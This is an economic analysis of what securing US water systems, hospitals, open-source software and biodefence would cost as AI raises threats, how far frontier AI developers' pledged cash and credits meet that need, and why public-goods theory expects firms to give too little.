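Programs in older languages such as C can read or overwrite memory they should not access, which causes many serious flaws. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. No national estimate of the cost of rewriting old code seems to exist, and any estimate would depend heavily on how much of the work AI can do. If a programmer costs $200,000 a year and can translate and test 10,000 lines a year, rewriting a million-line program costs $20 million. If AI makes the programmer ten times faster, the cost falls to $2 million plus the price of using the model.

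Much of the old code may not need rewriting. Google reported in 2024 that the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors had fallen from 76% in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers had written new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone.

#### Quantum-resistant encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects data today. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the US government's priority systems to encryption that resists such computers would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. The estimate combined figures from agencies and excluded national security systems, states and private companies, so the national cost must be much higher. Little of this cost is due to AI, because the government would need to make the change anyway. AI could make the change more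 urgent by speeding up research on breaking codes, and could lower its cost by finding old encryption in large programs.

#### Biodefence

In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former US officials and other experts, called for $10 billion a year over ten years. The money would pay for technology such as vaccines, treatments, rapid tests and early detection. A White House plan from the same year proposed $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or about $6.5–9.3 billion a year. The two plans overlap a great deal, so adding them together would count much of the same spending twice.

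Both plans responded to Covid-19 and were published before ChatGPT was released. Neither gives a separate cost for defending against pathogens designed with AI, and it may not be possible to calculate one. A hospital air-cleaning system, for example, protects patients from both natural and engineered viruses, so AI strengthens the case for buying one without adding a separate cost.

### Public money added and cut

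In the United States, the funding gap for state and local cyber defence has been growing because public spending has been falling and AI has raised the need.

The federal cybersecurity grant programme for state and local governments expired in September 2025. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that a bill to fund it through 2033 advanced in the House but did not pass the Senate. In November 2026, state technology leaders were still asking Congress to renew the programme, citing faster, AI-powered attacks (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026). Some recipients are still spending earlier awards, so the expiry has not yet had its full effect.

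MS-ISAC, the threat-warning centre for state and local bodies, used to run on $27 million a year. The federal government cut part of its funding in March 2025 and declined to renew its agreement with the centre that September. StateScoop's *Sen. Mark Warner to introduce bill to restore MS-ISAC funding* (2026) reports that the centre now runs on $1 million a month under its fee-based membership scheme, less than half its former budget. Warner's bill would authorise $50 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

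It is unclear how far towns can use their remaining grants to pay the centre. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announced that towns could use the grants to buy both membership and services. But SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) summarises July guidance that still forbids membership fees that bundle several services and allows only individual purchases.

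CISA, the federal cyber agency that gives local bodies free scans and risk assessments, has lost about a third of its staff. CyberMaterial, summarising a letter from Warner, adds that the agency faces a proposed $700 million budget cut for 2027. That cut is more than twice the $300 million that state and local associations want for their grants.

Congress has created some programmes for water utilities without funding them. The Congressional Research Service found no specified funding for two programmes, one offering cybersecurity help to water systems of all sizes and the other offering grants for advanced technology. But Congress has funded resilience grants for larger systems since 2023.

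Restoring all this money would return local defenders to roughly where they were before the cuts, but it would not pay for anything that AI has since made necessary.

### Why more money may buy less than expected

Most of these estimates assume that defenders can hire the people they need. A budget of $150,000 a year pays for about one experienced specialist. If each of the roughly 8,300 mid-sized US water systems tried to hire one, they would be competing for people who already have plenty of other offers. In the short run, some of the money would raise salaries and draw staff away from other defenders. Sharing one specialist among ten systems would cut the number needed to about 830, and would probably be better even if money were plentiful.

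Public programmes also take time to spend their money. GAO's *Cybersecurity* counted $172 million in grants for 839 state and local projects, or about $205,000 per project, by August 2024, almost three years after Congress approved about $1 billion. GAO also reported that officials worried about keeping projects going after the grants end, which is a reason to prefer steady funding to a single large sum.

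AI could reduce the need for staff, but it can also raise costs by finding more flaws to repair. If models find ten times as many flaws and cut the cost of each repair by 80%, the total repair bill doubles. If they cut it by 95%, the bill halves. So far, finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them, at least in open-source software. Physical work will not get cheaper in the same way. A model can identify an obsolete controller at a pumping station, but someone still has to buy a new one and install it on site. GAO's November report also lists obstacles for defenders, including the cost of AI tools, a shortage of people who know how to use them, and trouble fitting them into existing systems.

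The table has no total because the estimates overlap and mix one-time costs with annual ones. A city's water plant may appear in both the water and local government figures, and the water association based its illustration on awards from the state and local grant programme. A repair to a shared open-source library also lowers costs for every organisation that uses it.

| Area | Estimate | Date and method | Part due to AI | Reliability |
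|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water systems, initial help | $1.5–7.5 billion, once | 2026, average past grant times number of systems | Not separated, probably small | Low |
| US water systems serving more than 3,300 people | At most about $6.6 billion a year | New York's 2025 cost ceilings applied nationally | Not separated, probably small | Low, but useful as an upper limit |
| Rural hospitals, urgent repairs | $70–75 million, once | 2025, Microsoft's cost per hospital | Small | Fair for this narrow task |
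| US health sector, proposed data rules | $9 billion, then $6 billion a year | 2025, official estimate | Small | Fair, but much wider than hospitals |
| US state and local government | $300 million to $2.25 billion a year | 2025–2026, budget requests | Unknown | Low |
| Open-source security, general plan | $150 million over two years | 2022, list of costed projects | None | Fair when published, now out of date |
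| Open-source flaws awaiting report by Anthropic | $7–26 million to review, up to $158 million with repairs | 2026, number of flaws times assumed hours and pay | Nearly all | Low, and covers one company's findings |
| Rewriting old code in safer languages | No national estimate | None | Unknown | None |
| Quantum-resistant encryption, US government | $7.1 billion over 2025–2035 | 2024, agencies' estimates | Small | Fair, but excludes national security systems |
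| US biodefence | $6.5–10 billion a year | 2021, expert and government plans | Not separable | Fair for the plans, poor for AI's share |

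## How does the giving compare with the need?

Frontier developers have promised about $1.19 billion in money and help for outside defence, including $1 billion that OpenAI pledged in September 2026. Only about $39 million, or 3%, is clearly cash. This year's cash would cover perhaps a tenth of what open-source security needs. Nobody can yet say how much of the water utilities' need OpenAI's credits will meet, because the company has not published who received them.

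### Every gift in one table

The table counts each gift once, at the amount the donor announced, and excludes any parts that are clearly not outside defence. It omits Anthropic's April gift of $2.5 million because that was probably the company's share of the joint gift in March. If it was new money, the cash subtotal rises to $41.2 million.

| Programme | Pledge | Confirmed award, payment or use | Form |
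|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega's grants to March 2026 (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Citi) | Over $20 million | Over $20 million awarded | Cash |
| AI Safety Fund, two projects | At most $1.2 million | Awarded, exact sum unknown | Cash |
| Societal Resilience Fund (Microsoft and OpenAI) | $2 million | About $1.7 million traced to recipients | Cash |
| Python Software Foundation (Anthropic) | $1.5 million | Unknown | Cash |
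| Joint open-source gift (five developers) | $12.5 million | Unknown | Cash |
| Apache Software Foundation (Anthropic) | $1.5 million | Recipient confirmed the gift | Cash |
| **Cash subtotal** | **$38.7 million** | **At least $23 million** | |
| OpenAI's 2023 cybersecurity grants | $1 million | 28 grants, amounts unknown | Cash and credits |
| GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, 2026 expansion | $5.5 million | Unknown | Cash and credits |
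| **Mixed subtotal** | **$6.5 million** | **Unknown** | |
| OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity grants | $10 million | Four recipients named, amounts unknown | Credits |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Up to $100 million | Unknown | Credits |
| Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic) | $35 million | No recipient named | Credits |
| OpenAI's help after the water attacks | Up to $1 million | Some use, amount unknown | Credits and technical help |
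| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | $1 billion | Unknown | Subsidised access, training and support |
| **In-kind subtotal** | **$1.146 billion** | **Unknown** | |
| **All company gifts** | **$1.19 billion** | **At least $23 million** | |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants, counted separately | $0 to $130 million | Unknown | Foundation grant |

The count leaves out gifts with no available dollar value, including Google's support for university clinics, the engineers whom developers must lend to Akrites, OpenAI's discount for governments, and free use of OpenAI's biology model. It starts in 2023, but includes the earliest Alpha-Omega grants because the fund's total doesn't list them separately. It therefore excludes the $13.2 million that Google and YouTube promised fact-checkers in November 2022, which would raise the cash subtotal by about a third.

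OpenAI's $1 billion makes up 84% of the total. Without it, the developers' gifts come to about $191 million, and the share given in cash rises from a thirtieth to a fifth.

The total also depends heavily on what the credits are worth. If defenders value the in-kind support they use at 40 cents on the dollar, it is worth $46 million to them if they use a tenth of it and $413 million if they use nine-tenths. Adding the cash and mixed gifts at face value brings the total to between $91 million and $458 million. At the low end, the cash and mixed gifts provide half of the benefit, though they make up less than 4% of the announced total. The in-kind support could cost the developers from $17 million to $619 million. All these figures rest on assumed rates of use, and the 40 cents is also an assumption. They also treat the support as free, so any price OpenAI charges for "subsidised" access would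 lower its value to defenders.

### Open-source gifts and open-source need

Open-source security has the best match between gifts and estimates. Developers promised $15.5 million in cash in 2026, and the 2022 plan by the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF would have cost $150 million over two years. Two years is a fair period to compare because the Python gift covers two years and the joint gift would last about that long at Alpha-Omega's 2025 rate of spending. The cash equals about 10% of the plan's cost, and the plan predates the surge in AI-generated reports.

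Anthropic's $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers would raise this to about a third if the credits are valued at list price, or about a fifth if they are valued at 40 cents on the dollar and all of them are used.

Paying people to review the nearly 33,000 candidate flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported could cost $7–26 million. The same $15.5 million might cover that if the foundations spent it on nothing else, but repairs could bring the total to $158 million.

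### Utility support and utility need

OpenAI's offer of up to $1 million is the only gift in the table reserved for water systems. Water systems can also apply for the $1 billion, as can electric grids, local governments, banks, nonprofits and open-source projects.

If water systems received a fifth of the $1 billion, that $200 million would be 3–13% of the $1.5–7.5 billion that the American Water Works Association used to illustrate the cost of initial help. Under the generous valuation of credits, the $200 million would be worth $72 million, or 1–5% of that cost. Even the whole $1 billion, at list price, would cover at most two-thirds of it.

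Credits also help with only part of this work. In *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks* (Starks, 2026), the director of the water sector's threat-sharing centre listed the sector's biggest weaknesses as exposed equipment, vulnerable industrial controllers, insecure connections through outside contractors, and poor basic security at smaller utilities. Fixing most of these requires technicians as well as AI models.

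The other areas are harder to compare. No gift in the table is set aside for hospitals, although urgent repairs at every American rural hospital would cost $70–75 million, about 7% of OpenAI's $1 billion pledge. State and local governments asked for $300 million for one year, but their share of that pledge is unknown. Even if all of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million went to biodefence, it would cover at most 2% of one year of the cheaper national plan.

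### What if everyone got an equal share?

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, roughly 90,000 local governments and about 4,000 community banks, or 143,500 bodies in all. Dividing $1 billion equally gives each about $7,000. (The bank count is approximate, but an error of 500 banks would change the answer by only about $25.)

Many water systems belong to a local government, so this count includes some bodies twice. If every water system belonged to one, there would be 94,000 bodies and each would get about $10,600.

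In cash, $7,000 would pay for about 12 working days from an experienced specialist earning $150,000 a year. That is enough time to change default passwords, take exposed controllers off the internet and write a plan for responding to the next attack. The money would not cover round-the-clock monitoring. The same amount in credits would buy a lot of code review, which is of little use to a village that writes no code.

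A programme from three other companies shows what a more practical package might cost. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute are offering up to 500 utilities free software, hardware, installation and training. The $10 million comes to $20,000 per utility if all 500 places fill. At that rate, helping every community water system would cost $990 million, almost exactly what OpenAI has pledged for all its groups together. The three companies may be valuing their own products generously, so the real cost could be lower.

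An equal split will not happen, because OpenAI would have to approve nearly 800 organisations a day to reach them all in six months. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Many small utilities may also never apply. Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*, reported that just over 100 systems, about one in 500, had contacted the new Water Watch Center since it opened in August, soon after the attacks.

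An equal split would not be sensible either. Giving $100,000 to each of the 97 large water systems in which the 2024 federal assessment found serious weaknesses would cost $9.7 million, less than 1% of the pledge. Shared services cost less for small organisations. MS-ISAC once served more than 18,000 organisations on $27 million a year, or about $1,450 each. DEF CON Franklin, a project of volunteer security experts, will take another shared approach by paying companies to monitor utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. It is seeking charitable grants, but its founder said the federal government ultimately needs to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

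### Giving as a share of what developers earn and spend

Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's figures are less certain. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the company's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, at more than $40 billion in August. Parekh's personal newsletter, *AI* (2026), put it at about $70 billion by late November.

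The larger companies are easier to compare by capital spending, which pays for data centres, chips and other equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives their 2026 plans as $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta.

The next table assumes that the five donors split March's $12.5 million equally.

| Yardstick | Giving in 2026 | Ratio |
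|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September: $33.2 billion | $140.5 million, mostly credits at list price | 0.4% |
| The same revenue | $5.5 million in cash | 0.02% |
| OpenAI's revenue at November's pace: about $70 billion a year | $1.01 billion, nearly all in kind at list price | 1.4% |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google and Microsoft: $585–595 billion | $13 million, including GitHub's fund | 0.002% |

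Amazon, Google and Microsoft will spend $13 million on capital in about 12 minutes, but this does not mean they have plenty of spare cash. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, all but Microsoft spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in. SpaceX, also one of the five, owns the developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion this year. Neither SpaceX nor Meta has a gift in the table.

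OpenAI's 1.4% is calculated at list price, which makes it look generous by comparison. If defenders use half of the help and providing it costs OpenAI 30 cents per dollar of list price, the cost is about $152 million, or 0.2% of revenue.

Giving as a share of revenue is useful for comparing the effort of donors of different sizes, but it cannot show whether the money is enough, because need depends on how many systems are weak and what repairs cost. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, so its $140.5 million in gifts fell from 0.22% of annual revenue to 0.17%, although defenders received no less money. A developer could also give a very high share and still leave most of the work undone. If OpenAI and Anthropic each gave 1% of revenue at their latest run rates, they would provide about $1.5 billion a year, less than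 a quarter of the annual cost of the cheaper biodefence plan.

#### Political spending

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying from January to June. That is slightly more than all the cash gifts in the first table combined, though the group includes companies such as Snap that do not train frontier models.

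Meta's lobbying spending over nine months adds up to about $19 million. *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026) reports $7.1 million for the first quarter, Issue One reports nearly $6 million for the second, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for the third.

The two younger companies compare more favourably. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about $3.6 million on lobbying, less than its likely cash gifts of $5.5 million to open-source foundations. OpenAI spent $2.2 million, slightly less than its likely gift of $2.5 million. But the combined lobbying spending of these two companies and the chipmaker Nvidia was 61% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

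Election money is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. This is over four times the cash subtotal, but it includes personal donations, which are weak evidence of what the companies themselves chose to give, and the groups had not spent all of it on races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put election spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million. Crypto accounted for about $170 million of that, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI groups. Two AI networks spent $21.3 million on a single New York primary (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), which is more than developers promised open-source foundations in cash all year.

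Anthropic offers the clearest comparison between a company's political and defence giving. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group, which is about seven times its cash gifts for outside defence in 2026. At list price, its credits for defenders are worth more than three times the political gift. If defenders use half of the credits and value those at 40 cents per dollar of list price, the credits are worth $27 million, less than the political gift.

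### Defenders outside the United States

The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but most of the help that developers have promised to particular defenders goes there first. OpenAI gives American organisations priority for its $1 billion, and it put no dollar value on its offer to Ukraine. Glasswing's expansion reached more than 15 countries, but Anthropic has not said how much of the credit went abroad.

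The cash gift that most clearly supports defenders abroad is the €700,000 Microsoft paid International IDEA to train election officials and others. It is about 2% of the cash subtotal, and the project ended in October 2025.

Open-source repairs partly make up for this, since a hospital in Kenya can install the same free update as one in Ohio. But the Kenyan hospital still needs someone to install it, and none of the cash gifts seems to pay for that work abroad.

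## Why does economic theory expect firms to give too little, and why do they give at all?

A company that pays to repair shared software bears the whole cost but keeps only part of the benefit. Economists have long used this mismatch to explain why public goods get too little money. Their standard model also implies that a law forcing one company to give more may add nothing to the total, and that a company should give nothing if others already give enough. Since developers do give, they must have reasons that the model leaves out.

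### The right amount of a public good

In a 1954 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition economists still use to determine the right amount of a public good. He later described the paper as a mathematical version of a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had worked on for 75 years.

A group should keep adding to a public good until the next unit costs as much as all its members together would pay for it. The lecture *Public Goods and Private Goods* illustrates this with two flatmates, Cecil and Dorothy, who are choosing the size of their shared flat. Suppose another square metre costs $30 a month and is worth $20 to Cecil and $15 to Dorothy. They should take it, because it is worth $35 to them together, but neither would pay for it alone.

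The same reasoning applies to defence. Let G be total spending on outside defence, and suppose its benefit to society is 2√(AG), where A is $10 billion. This value of A keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of need. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The next dollar brings √(A/G) dollars of benefit, which is more than a dollar until G reaches A. The best amount to spend is therefore $10 billion, which produces $20 billion of benefit.

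### What developers pay when each decides alone

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, worked out what happens when nobody coordinates the donors. Economists have since applied their model to military alliances, households and open-source software. It has four steps:

1. Each donor divides its income between its own spending and a gift to the public good.
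2. It takes the other donors' gifts as fixed.
3. It gives until the next dollar of the public good is worth only one dollar to itself. If the others' gifts have already reached that point, it gives nothing.
4. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of gifts that no donor wants to change as long as the others keep theirs the same.

The shortfall comes from the third step, where each donor counts only its own benefit. Samuelson's condition counts everyone's.

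In the example, a developer that captures a share s of the benefit gains s√(A/G) from the next dollar spent. It keeps giving until that gain falls to one dollar, which happens when G = s²A. If s is 0.1, it stops when total spending reaches 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Another dollar would then bring society $10 of benefit, but the developer would receive only $1 of it.

Adding more developers does not raise total spending. If four developers each capture a tenth of the benefit, each wants total spending of $100 million and stops paying once the total reaches that level. The four might pay $25 million each, while ten such developers might pay $10 million each. If one developer captured a fifth of the benefit instead, it would want total spending of $400 million and pay for all of it, and the others would give nothing.

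The four would spend much more if they decided jointly. Their combined share is 0.4, so they would fund 0.4² × $10 billion, or $1.6 billion.

| How the four developers decide | Total spending | Each developer's benefit minus its payment |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | $100 million | $175 million |
| They decide jointly and pay equally | $1.6 billion | $400 million |
| They pay equally for the amount that is best for society | $10 billion | A loss of $500 million |

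Each developer is better off with the joint decision than without it, but would gain even more if the other three paid and it did not. If three developers paid $400 million each and the fourth paid nothing, the fourth would gain about $693 million. Even if every developer kept to the agreement, together they would give far less than $10 billion, because 60% of the benefit goes to people outside the agreement, such as hospital patients and bank customers.

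### Why forcing one developer to pay may add nothing

Suppose the four developers pay $25 million each and a new law makes one of them pay $40 million. The other three still want a total of $100 million, so they cut their gifts to $20 million each. The law has moved $15 million of the cost from three companies to one without increasing total spending on defence.

Under a mandate, the four firms stop making the $100 million in voluntary gifts, so the mandate adds money only if the required payments total more than that. If the law requires $30 million from each firm, it collects $120 million but adds only $20 million. If it requires $2.5 billion from each, total spending reaches the best level and losing the voluntary gifts hardly matters.

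Economists call this result neutrality. Warr first proved it in 1983, and Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short version of the proof. Let wᵢ be a donor's income and Rᵢ the total that the other donors give. The donor's own spending plus its gift equals wᵢ. Adding Rᵢ to both sides shows that its own spending plus G equals wᵢ + Rᵢ, so the donor is in effect choosing G out of that combined sum. If a larger sum always makes it want a larger G, then each value of G corresponds to exactly one value of the sum, which we can write as hᵢ(G):

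wᵢ + Rᵢ = hᵢ(G)

Adding this up over n donors, whose incomes total W, gives:

W + (n − 1)G = h₁(G) + h₂(G) + … + hₙ(G)

Individual incomes no longer appear in the equation. Moving money from one donor to another leaves W unchanged, so G does not change either. By the same logic, if a government taxes the donors and spends the money on the same public good, they cut their gifts by exactly the amount of the tax.

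Neutrality depends on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for AI developers:

- **Donors care only about the total.** A company that wants credit for its own gift has less reason to cut it when a rival pays more.
- **The money comes from companies that already give, and none loses more than it was giving.** A levy on a company that gave nothing normally raises the total, though by less than the levy. (In the worked example it would add nothing, because a developer's wealth there has no effect on how much defence it wants.)
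- **Prices stay the same.** If new money pushes up the pay of security engineers, for example, each donor's dollar buys less.
- **Donors fund the same thing, or their causes overlap.** Suppose one company gives only to Alpha-Omega, another gives to both Alpha-Omega and Apache, and a third gives only to Apache. If a law moves income from the first company to the third, the second can shift its money from Apache to Alpha-Omega and undo the effect on both.
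- **Donors can see what others give.** Developers publish their pledges but rarely their payments, so a rival would struggle to adjust its own gift precisely.

Some economists have found neutrality hard to believe. Faias and colleagues quote two who called it "apparently implausible".

### How much giving falls in practice

Studies have found that government funding crowds out more private giving to charities than one might expect. *Charitable Giving* (Andreoni and Payne, 2013) reviews the evidence. Each dollar of American public spending on social welfare reduced the income of faith-based groups by about 67 cents. For American charities in social welfare and community development, a dollar of government grants displaced about 70 to 75 cents of private giving. In Canada, the figure was close to a dollar.

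But in the American data, at least 70% of the fall came from charities putting less effort into fundraising once they had a grant, rather than from donors deciding to give less. In Canada, individuals who gave directly gave more. The losses there came from fundraising events and from foundations and other charities, which probably knew more about the recipients' finances.

Crowding out also varies by cause. Andreoni and Payne found no evidence of it for health or overseas relief, although the estimates were imprecise. Government research grants may even attract private money to universities, because donors treat the grants as a sign of quality.

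Laboratory experiments remove the effect of fundraising. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. Participants could give money for the Red Cross to buy the child books, and the researchers varied the size of their own earlier gift. Crowding out was 97% when the researchers' gift was small and 82% when it was large. The likely reason is that a child who already has many books needs another one less, so the satisfaction of giving matters more.

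Other experiments have found anything from no crowding out to complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* could not reject complete crowding out in two of its three comparisons. In another study, the result depended on how the money was described. Participants told only that a charity would start with $2 or $5 did not reduce their giving, while those told that the same money had been taken from their own $20 as a tax reduced it by the full amount. A developer would know that a levy was a tax, so its response might well be closer to the second group's.

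None of these studies examined large companies. Developers are probably more like the well-informed Canadian foundations than like individual donors, which suggests substantial crowding out. Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation is consistent with this, since it in effect replaced a federal grant that the foundation had decided not to pursue. But a single case cannot establish that Anthropic would have given less if the foundation had taken the federal money.

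Crowding out also has a limit, because a company cannot cut a gift below zero. A $500 million levy for open-source security would still add at least $484 million, even if the developers cancelled all $15.5 million of their cash gifts for 2026 in response.

### When protection is not a simple sum

The example assumes that every dollar adds to the same total, whoever pays it. This is reasonable for reviewing AI-generated bug reports, where an hour of work by one company's engineer helps as much as an hour by another's. Other kinds of defence depend on the single best effort or on the weakest participant.

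Writing a patch is a best-effort problem, because once one team has produced a good patch for a flaw, a second adds almost nothing. If the benefit depended only on the largest single payment, one of the four developers would pay $100 million and the others nothing. The one that paid would be $100 million better off and each of the others $200 million better off, so each would rather wait for another to pay. Developers that do not talk to each other may also duplicate work, as happened with many of the reports sent to Akrites, the joint effort on open-source flaws.

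Keeping an unpatched flaw secret depends on the participant with the weakest security. If Akrites shares the details with 20 companies and one of them has poor security, an intruder can steal them from that company, however well the other 19 protect them.

Free riding is less tempting in this case because a developer that cuts its spending immediately lowers its own protection. Suppose total protection is four times the lowest amount that any of the four developers spends. Each developer then wants to match the others at any common level up to $400 million. At $400 million each, they spend $1.6 billion in total, the same as under a joint decision, and no one has to enforce it. But spending can also stay near zero, because a developer that raises its spending alone gains nothing. If one developer gets only half as much benefit as the others, it will spend no more than $100 million, and the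 others will have no reason to exceed that.

| What protection depends on | Cyber example | What the four developers might pay | Most useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of everyone's effort | Reviewing bug reports | $100 million in total | More money from anyone |
| The best single effort | Writing a patch for a shared library | $100 million from one, nothing from the rest | Agreement on who does the work |
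| The weakest participant | Keeping an unpatched flaw secret | Between nothing and $400 million each | Help for the weakest participant |

Small water utilities are mostly separate, so their overall protection is closer to the sum of each utility's protection, weighted by the number of people it serves, than to the protection of the weakest one. An attack on the plant in Braham, Minnesota, does not stop the water in Minneapolis. The weakest utility determines overall protection only where systems are connected, for instance if an intruder can use a town's account to enter a state network.

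### Why developers give anyway

A more basic problem with the simple model is that it often predicts no giving at all. G includes everyone's spending, and the federal cyber grants for state and local governments alone averaged about $250 million a year while they lasted. That already exceeds the $100 million at which a developer with a 10% share stops giving in the worked example. Developers have given anyway, and economists have suggested several motives.

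| Motive | Predicted size | Predicted form | Predicted timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from giving | Rises with the donor's wealth and falls little when others give | Gifts in the donor's own name | Whenever the donor has money to spare |
| Customers who pay for good conduct | About what those customers would have given themselves | Part of the product, with the cost in its price | Continuous, rising with sales |
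| Sales of a related product | Large at list price, smaller at cost | The donor's own product | At launches, while customers are choosing suppliers |
| Forestalling regulation | Just enough to make a campaign for a law not worth its cost | Visible steps that resemble the expected law | While a law is likely but has not passed |

#### Satisfaction from giving

People may give out of sympathy or guilt, under social pressure, or because giving feels good. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) calls this last motive "warm glow" and adds such motives to the standard model. If donors value their own gifts as well as the total contributed, crowding out is incomplete. The paper also concludes that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total.

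Firms may give because their founders and staff want to work for a generous employer. The evidence only partly supports this motive. Developers attach their names to separate programmes and give round sums, which someone who cared only about the total would have little reason to do. But their gifts have not reliably grown with their wealth. For example, they have not contributed to the AI Safety Fund a second time.

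The motive may also be weak in general. In the experiment with children's books, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated that warm glow had, on average, less than a twentieth of the weight of concern for the child. Only 9% of participants seemed to give for warm glow alone. Helping a particular child is very different from funding software repairs, so the balance could differ for developers.

#### Customers who pay for good conduct

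A company can give without losing profit if its customers are willing to pay for it. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models a market in which some customers care about a public good and others do not. Competing companies sell a plain product at cost and an ethical version at a higher price, and the difference exactly covers the company's contribution. Customers who do not care buy the plain version and lose nothing, so the arrangement leaves no one worse off.

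But each caring customer still considers only its own benefit. If n such customers each gain f(G) from an amount G of the public good, and a unit of it costs α, the companies provide it until one customer's gain from the next unit, f′(G), equals α. The best amount is where the customers' combined gain from the next unit, n × f′(G), equals α. This is the same shortfall as when the customers give directly. If the AI developers' customers included ten large banks that each captured a tenth of the benefit in the worked example, the banks would together pay for $100 million of defence through higher prices, while the best amount would still be $10 billion.

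Competition makes the problem worse. Besley and Ghatak show that a higher standard of giving could make all the caring customers better off, but a rival could win them over with a lower price and a smaller contribution. They also cite British survey data in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but only about 5% consistently did so when shopping.

This motive doesn't fit the developers' record well. None of them seems to sell a more expensive version of its model to fund outside defence, and they have announced large gifts occasionally rather than giving a steady share of sales. The theory may fit employees better. Besley and Ghatak note that it also applies to workers who accept less pay from an employer they approve of, and AI companies compete hard for staff. A small, visible gift could be worth its cost if it helped to keep a few leading researchers.

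#### Sales of a related product

A gift can also increase demand for something the donor sells. Suppose each dollar a developer spends on defence brings back r dollars of later profit, so the net cost of giving a dollar is 1 − r. The developer then gives until G = s²A/(1 − r)². If half of each dollar comes back, the developer with a 10% share funds $400 million instead of $100 million. If 90 cents comes back, it funds the full $10 billion.

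This result is too optimistic because the developer profits only from defences that use its product. It has a reason to give credits to a utility that might become a customer, but that reason doesn't extend to replacing the utility's old pump controller.

A donor with this motive would be expected to give its own product, and most of the developers' support takes that form. OpenAI's largest pledge fits especially well. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, reported that the company would help defenders deploy its models within their existing security systems, and changing supplier costs money once staff rely on such a connection. The timing also fits, because OpenAI unveiled its new Astra model on the same day as the pledge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*.

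The motive does not explain the cash gifts to open-source foundations, which do not require anyone to buy an AI model. The simple theory may be enough to explain those gifts, because developers run their own businesses on open-source code and so keep a share of the benefit from each repair.

#### Giving to forestall regulation

A company may also volunteer something now to avoid a stricter law later. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that organising a political campaign takes consumers money and time, so if companies volunteer enough, campaigning for more is no longer worthwhile.

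Suppose a law would bring voters $300 million of protection, and a campaign to pass it would cost them $100 million. They would gain $200 million, so they campaign. If the companies voluntarily provide protection worth $201 million, the law would add only $99 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the voters don't campaign. They end up $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won, and the companies avoid having to provide the rest of the protection the law would have required. Voluntary action can therefore benefit both sides even when its purpose is to prevent regulation. However, the voters do worse if the companies fail to deliver what they promised, or stop once the campaign has disbanded.

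There is evidence for this behaviour in another industry. Maxwell and colleagues found that American companies released less toxic chemical waste when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. The companies may have had other reasons. Lyon, in *Green firms bearing gifts*, called the sudden change to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious", but acknowledged that cutting pollution might also cut costs. Innes and Sam (2008) list further possible motives, including fewer inspections, protection from lawsuits and boycotts, and stricter standards that raise rivals' costs.

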